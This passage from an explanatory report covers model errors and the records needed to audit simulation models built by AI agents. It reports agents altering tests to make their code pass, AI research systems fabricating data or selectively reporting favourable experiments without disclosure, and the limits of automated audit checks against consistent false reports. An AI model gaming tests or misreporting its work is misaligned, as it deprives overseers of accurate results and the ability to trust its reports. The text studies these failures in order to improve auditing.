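Some published errors would have failed a stricter test with an exact answer. Pielke Jr. (2026), in *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, reran a 2025 study by Callahan and Mankin that blames fossil-fuel companies for $28 trillion of losses from extreme heat. He got $28 trillion with temperatures in Celsius, $43 trillion in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion in Kelvin. Changing the temperature scale should make no difference at all. The study multiplies the temperature of hot spells, H, by a region's average temperature, M, and adding a constant c to both gives

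(H + c)(M + c) = HM + c(H + M) + c²

Separate terms for H and M can absorb the extra pieces, but Pielke found that the loss calculation had dropped average-temperature terms that were in the original statistical analysis. The formula would pass a dimensional check in every scale, so testing it requires converting the inputs and rerunning the program.

Pielke also removed 14 suspicious figures for Honduras, out of more than 20,000, and the loss fell by a third. There too, the data had switched to a new source. Another correction, properly aligning the delayed effects, raised the total loss to $39 trillion. With all four of his corrections, the result ranged from a $2 trillion loss to a $5 trillion gain. Pielke has long opposed this kind of study, and Callahan and Mankin may contest his choices. But he published his code, so others can check the temperature test.

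A simple special case could have caught a mistake that appears in two other retracted Nature papers. On a grid of latitude and longitude, cells near the poles cover less area than cells near the equator, so a global average has to weight them by area. A 2021 study of evaporation from land used a plain average of rainfall instead. It calculated evaporation as whatever was left in the water budget:

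evaporation = rainfall − river flow − change in stored water

Checking that this budget closes can't expose the mistake, because the way evaporation is calculated forces it to close. According to Retraction Watch's *NASA researchers retract Nature paper on climate change and evapotranspiration*, the climate researcher Ning Ma and others pointed out the error.

Suppose a tester gives the averaging code a made-up planet with 1 mm of rain north of 60° latitude and none elsewhere. That region covers 6.7% of the globe, so the correct average is 0.067 mm. A plain average that doesn't weight grid cells by area gives 0.167 mm. If the same amount of rain fell everywhere, both methods would give the same result and the test would not reveal the fault.

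Missing area weights turned up again in a June 2025 paper on drought. Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* reports that the paper's code also handled dates wrongly when selecting data, and that one figure used values from an outdated version of a model. The authors found the mistakes themselves and retracted the paper in September 2026. Neither of the two reviewers had raised any of them. The authors originally estimated that a thirstier atmosphere had made droughts about 40% more severe, and the lead author expects the corrected figure to be slightly lower.

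### Checking input data automatically

Software can catch some of these faults before a model runs. In *Model Input Verification of Large Scale Simulations* (2024), Neykova and Groen present FabGuard, a set of tools that checks input files against written rules. They tried it on models of refugee movements, evacuations and disease.

Some rules apply to a single number (a population can't be negative), and others compare files. In the refugee model, every route has to connect two places on the list of locations, and a border can't close before the simulation begins. When a rule fails, FabGuard reports the rows and values responsible. It checked 12,000 files in 140 seconds, which is fast enough to run it after every change.

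Writing the rules takes effort, so Neykova and Groen asked language models to propose them. For the refugee model, the language models proposed 22 of the 23 rules its developers had written, found errors in some existing rules and suggested valid new ones. But matching known rules is a limited test, because the faults that matter may break a rule that neither the developers nor the AI thought of. A person still has to choose the files and check the proposed rules.

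A rule that flags any region whose output changes by more than half in a year would have caught the errors in both Uzbekistan and Honduras. It would also flag real collapses, such as those caused by wars, so the software shouldn't delete what it flags. Comparing each country's regional figures with an independent national total would be better, because that can distinguish a collapse from a conversion error. For FUND, a rule against an optimum 17°C away from today's climate would have drawn attention to the parameter, though perhaps not to the denominator.

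Refugee modellers sometimes enter the coordinates of a town that has the right name but is in the wrong country. These coordinates would pass a format check because they are valid numbers, so the error is caught only if the rule includes the country's borders. An agent that looks up its own inputs could easily make the same mistake, so the rules should come from the specification rather than from the data the agent collected.

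### The errors nobody has found

These cases can't show how often each check works, because they include only errors that someone discovered. Suppose 100 studies each contain one serious fault. In 20 of them, the fault is one country's bad data, and leave-one-out tests expose 15 of those. In the other 80, a wrong assumption affects every country equally, and nobody notices. Leave-one-out tests would then have caught every known fault, but only 15% of all the faults.

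Studies of software defects have the same difficulty. In a 2012 paper, Jon Pipitone and Steve Easterbrook analysed bug reports and fixes for leading global climate models and found far fewer defects per line of code than in well-known open-source programs of similar size. Part of the reason may be that climate modellers constantly test their code by running it and studying the results. But these counts include only defects that somebody has noticed and recorded. People report a crash within hours. If a limit on cloud ice makes the simulated climate slightly too sensitive to greenhouse gases, they may not recognise it as a defect until someone simulates an ice age.

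A low count is therefore weak evidence that few faults remain. It would be stronger if the study also measured how hard people had looked, for example by having several teams search the same code. If one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice, some faults are much harder to find than others, and if both teams miss the hard ones, the estimate is too low. Two AI checkers that miss the same kinds of fault would produce long, overlapping lists, and the low total would be falsely reassuring.

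Modellers can also test their checks by deliberately repeating past errors. They can multiply one country's early data by ten, drop five rows from an average, remove the area weights or put an arbitrary limit on a cloud variable, and see which checks catch each error. This gives a more realistic detection rate than deleting random terms, but only for mistakes that somebody has already made and found.

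## What records does an outsider need to audit an AI-built model?

Thomas Herndon found the countries missing from Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation because they sent him their spreadsheet. An outsider learns less from the finished files of an AI-built model, since they don't show which choices the agent made on its own or what it tried earlier. An auditor also needs the model's provenance, a record of where each equation, parameter, dataset, line of code and result came from.

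| Auditor's question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | The original request, and every version of the specification with the date, author and reason for each change |
| Who chose each assumption? | The value, unit and source of each parameter, whether a person or an agent chose it, and who approved it |
| What did the agent try and drop? | All prompts and instructions, the name and version of the AI model, a full log of its actions, and the failed runs |
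| Which tests came before the result? | Each test with its author and date, and any later change to the test or its tolerance |
| What would change the conclusion? | Runs with other defensible assumptions, including those that gave a different answer |
| Can someone else repeat the run? | Code, input data, random seeds, software versions and type of machine |

Gozzi and colleagues published an agent's plan and final report for the Italian epidemic study, so a reader can try such an audit. The request described a vaccine that "reduces transmission by ≈85%". This could mean that vaccinated people are less likely to catch the virus, or that they are less likely to pass it on. The agent assumed the first, which is what the researchers meant, but its final report doesn't mention the choice. The agent also started the epidemic with about 100 exposed and 100 infectious people, a convention it took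 from an example in the software's instructions.

Before running the simulation, the agent wrote a test into the plan. Without vaccination, 85–90% of people should catch the virus, or somewhat fewer because of the age groups. The simulation gave 80.4%. The agent had firmly ruled out only results near 0% or 100%, so almost any figure would have passed. It also linked the expected range to the formula 1 − 1/R0, which gives 60% for an R0 of 2.5, whereas the final-size equation gives 89%.

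The plan set contact restrictions for the four weeks before and the four weeks after the peak in hospital patients. In the final report, the peak is on 10 April and the restrictions run from 20 March to 15 May, three weeks before to five weeks after. The report doesn't explain the difference. It may be harmless, but an auditor would need the plan to notice it.

### Why an agent's own account is not enough

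A log made during the work matters more when an AI agent built the model than when a person did. A person can often explain a choice a year later, but an agent's session has usually ended by then. Asking the same AI system again produces a new explanation based on whatever files remain, and repeating the original request may produce a different model.

Failed runs also matter more, because an agent can make so many attempts. If a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing a weak test by luck, an agent that makes 20 independent faulty attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. An auditor who sees only the passing version would trust the test far too much. The history of the tests matters too, because an agent can change a test to fit its program, as happened in 12% of the failed runs that Hamdi and colleagues examined.

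Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. The researchers invented a task, working out hidden rules for strings of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have seen it in training. Both systems sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning this in their papers. When choosing which experiments to report, both also favoured those that scored well on the final test data, which makes a method look better than it is.

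The researchers then had a language model look for faults of this kind. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Software can compare an agent's report with its files, but this works only if the files are accurate. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested such a check in CrossAudit, Dong's own auditing system. The check flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log. It flagged none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result. When an AI auditor from a different company than the agent's reviewed those 25, it flagged 23.

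In the epidemic example, an agent could write 89% in all three places while the program with the exchanged rates gives 58%. Rerunning the program would expose this, so an auditor needs working code as well as a log. The log should also come from the software that runs the agent, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

CrossAudit issues a receipt for each version that passes. The receipt identifies the exact files and rules that the auditor used. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the findings. The hash changes if anyone alters the findings, and an outsider can recalculate it without trusting the person who ran the audit.

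An auditor also has to know what each piece of code is for. Dong had an AI auditor read programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem, and it read each program eight times. When its instructions began with the whole problem, it raised a serious objection to 69% of the correct programs in at least one reading, sometimes because a program didn't solve the rest of the problem. When the instructions named the step, that share fell to 36%, but the auditor also caught fewer of the faulty programs, 73% instead of 88%.

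### Records from the Epydemix Agent Framework

The agents in the Italian study worked through the Epydemix Agent Framework, which Gozzi and colleagues added to their epidemic software, Epydemix. It produces several of the records in the table automatically:

1. The agent looks up the available models in a registry. For each parameter, the registry lists the meaning, unit, permitted range and default value.

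2. The agent writes a scenario file of about 20 lines, which sets the population, dates and parameters. For each alternative strategy, it writes a shorter file that contains only the differences.

3. Software checks each file against the registry. The agent is told to run nothing until the file passes.

4. Software runs the simulation and saves the results in a folder, along with a copy of the scenario file, the version of Epydemix, the parameter values and the number of people who moved between groups each day.

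5. The agent asks the software for summaries, such as the date of the peak, and compares the strategies.

An auditor can see how two strategies differ by reading a few lines. The auditor can also use the saved daily movements to repeat the agent's calculation of the share infected.

The range check can't catch the swapped rates, because 0.2 and 1/3 per day are both reasonable values for either rate. The published list of what each folder contains leaves out the user's request, the name of the AI model and the reasons for its choices, so somebody has to save those separately.

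Gozzi and colleagues compared agents that used the framework with agents that worked directly with the Epydemix code and its documentation. They ran each of five tasks five times in each condition, 50 sessions in all, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the median cost and duration of a session.

| Task | Cost, direct | Cost, framework | Time, direct | Time, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
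| Compare the timing of restrictions | $0.79 | $0.72 | 160 s | 169 s |
| Fit a model to data | $0.89 | $0.64 | 214 s | 156 s |
| Fit a model, then project ahead | $1.31 | $0.67 | 226 s | 119 s |
| Find the best date for a school closure | $1.01 | $1.82 | 292 s | 594 s |
| Measles at different vaccination levels | $1.56 | $1.37 | 644 s | 519 s |

The framework clearly reduced the cost of the two tasks that involved fitting, but it raised the cost of the school-closure task, which required simulating 18 closure dates, by 81%. With the framework, the agent gave each date its own scenario file, results and random seed, so an auditor can rerun any one of them. Without it, the agents ran all 18 dates in a single loop, saved the results in a different format in each of the five sessions, and kept the full results for each date in only three. An extra 81 cents seems a small price for better records.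 But the comparison measured only the agents' time, effort and cost, so it doesn't show whether the framework made their models more accurate.

The framework also couldn't make a vague request precise. Three of the four framework runs set the "high" vaccination rate in the Italian study at between 1% and 1.3% of people a day. The fourth set it at 0.5%, which the agent in the printed run had used as its "moderate" rate.

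That choice reversed one of the study's conclusions. In the printed run, hospital patients peaked at 3,183 with rapid vaccination and at 15,299 with slower vaccination combined with contact restrictions. In the run with the 0.5% rate, rapid vaccination led to a peak of 45,161. The combined strategy did better in that run, since the average and spread that Gozzi and colleagues report for it mean it can't have peaked above about 33,000 in any of the four runs. Both strategies still stayed below the limit of 55,000 beds. All the scenario files were valid. An auditor could find the cause by comparing them, but a health ministry that commissioned only one run would have had only one file.

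### What existing standards ask for

Modellers already have several standards for records, but most assume that people build the models. The most useful one for showing who decided what is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guide to checking its own analysis. It recommends a log of assumptions that gives the likely effect and reliability of each one, who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. With such a log, someone would have had to approve a figure for "high" before the Italian study began.

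The guide also requires the person who checks an analysis to be independent of the person who produced it, and it makes one individual accountable for each role. An AI agent could do the analyst's work under these rules, but a person would still be accountable for it.

Modellers who follow NASA's new handbook for its modelling standard (2026) report any acceptance criteria the model failed, any assumptions a run violated, and any warnings or errors during the run. They also report the qualifications of the people involved. For an agent, the closest equivalent is probably its record on similar tasks. The handbook calls for an assessment of how AI affects a model's credibility, including when AI automates part of the work. But its detailed advice on AI is mostly about training data and neural networks, so it is less relevant if an agent writes ordinary simulation code.

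For models with learned parts, Jakeman and colleagues recommend recording how the developers processed the data, which other model structures they considered, and how they chose settings such as network size.

Epidemic modellers have a checklist of 22 questions about a paper's software, code, data and methods. In *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist* (Pokutnaya, Van Panhuis and colleagues, 2023), four reviewers applied it to 46 COVID-19 papers from early in the pandemic. About 70% of the papers provided their input data, but only 25% provided their code, and only 19% explained clearly how the data, software and code together produced the results. Missing code was also the main obstacle when Henderson and colleagues tried to rerun COVID-era models.

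The reviewers agreed closely on whether a paper named its operating system, but much less on the questions about data. Their agreement scores were 0.90 and 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. One likely reason for the low score is that the checklist didn't specify whether parameters counted as input data; a revised version now counts them. Reviewers would probably disagree in the same way over a question such as "Did the agent document its assumptions?"

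Two other formats are common for simulations of individual people or animals. ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) is for describing the model, and TRACE is for recording how modellers developed and tested it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for models of medical devices, ASME V&V 40, adapts several of NASA's ideas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a seven-step assessment of AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. That document was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026).

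| Standard | Intended for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious-disease checklist | published epidemic models | tested and revised in 2023 |
| ODD | descriptions of simulations of individuals | published in 2006, updated in 2020 |
| TRACE | records of a model's development and testing | proposed in 2010, revised in 2014 |
| NASA standard | models behind NASA's decisions | current version from 2024, required only where a NASA programme or office adopts it |
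| ASME V&V 40 | models of medical devices | published in 2018 |
| AQuA Book | UK government analysis | revised in 2025 |
| FDA guidance | AI results used in decisions about drugs | draft from January 2025, not binding |

An organisation that uses coding agents could start with the AQuA Book's log of assumptions and add the prompts, the failed runs and the history of the tests.

### Working back from the code to a description

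When code arrives without a usable description, an AI system can write one for an auditor to compare with the specification. In *Reversed Model Verification by Inferring Conceptual Models from Simulation Code*, Neykova and Groen (2025) tried this on Flee, a 5,000-line program that simulates where refugees go. They gave the code to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and asked for diagrams showing the order of events, how a refugee chooses a route, and how the parts of the program connect.

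The three diagrams were mostly right but had 16 faults between them, including four wrong arrows and four wrong labels. One diagram showed conflict zones being updated at the wrong point in the sequence, and the order of events can change a simulation's results. The AI did correctly describe a feature called marker locations that no published account of Flee had clearly covered. Newer AI systems would probably make fewer mistakes, but Neykova and Groen could spot the faults because they knew the code well, and an outside auditor usually doesn't.

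An accurate description of the epidemic program with the swapped rates would say that people become infectious after five days on average and recover three days later. The specification says three days and then five, so a reader would notice the error without running any code.

The AI that writes the description shouldn't see the specification, because it might repeat it. Comments in the code carry a similar risk. Neykova and Groen suspect that good comments help an AI describe a program, but a comment that says "infectious for 5 days" next to a recovery rate of 1/3 could lead the AI to miss the error. An auditor could avoid this by deleting the comments first.

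### Too much to read, and data that nobody may share

Full logs can be very large. The 50 Epydemix sessions lasted only 4.6 hours in total, but they used about 84 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The agents wrote about 1% of these tokens and read the rest, much of it probably more than once.

An auditor who reads a random sample of a log can easily miss serious mistakes if they are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices and ten of them are bad. An auditor who checks 50 at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones, and would have to check about 300 to raise that to 97%. Beginning with the choices that affect the conclusion most, such as the vaccination rates in the Italian study, is better. The AQuA Book also advises matching the effort to the likelihood and consequences of an error.

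AI can do some of the reading. *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series* (Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai, 2026) describes AutoCred, a system that plots a simulation's output and scores how well it fits a written description. Scoring takes about 15 seconds per run. On 50 snapshots of simulated flocks, AutoCred typically assigned a probability of 76–86% to the labels people had chosen, compared with 50% for guessing. AutoCred is promising as a first screening, but it doesn't examine the code, so it could easily give a high score to the epidemic model with the exchanged rates.

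Confidential data make a model harder to audit. A hospital can't publish its patients' records for outsiders to check, and an agent's log may contain parts of those records too. One solution is an independent reviewer inside the organisation. HM Revenue and Customs, the UK's tax authority, has a small team that reviews analysis from across the department, including some of its most important models. Outsiders can also test the code on made-up data with a known answer. If the organisation publishes a hash of the real data before the run, the inside reviewer can later confirm that nobody has swapped the file.

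Using AI to audit a model can create a confidentiality problem. NASA warns that many commercial AI tools train on what users enter, which makes them unsuitable for data that isn't already public. NASA also points out that outsiders often can't examine an AI model or its training data, and that even "open" models often come without their training data. An auditor can therefore record which AI model built a simulation but may be unable to find out what data that model was trained on.
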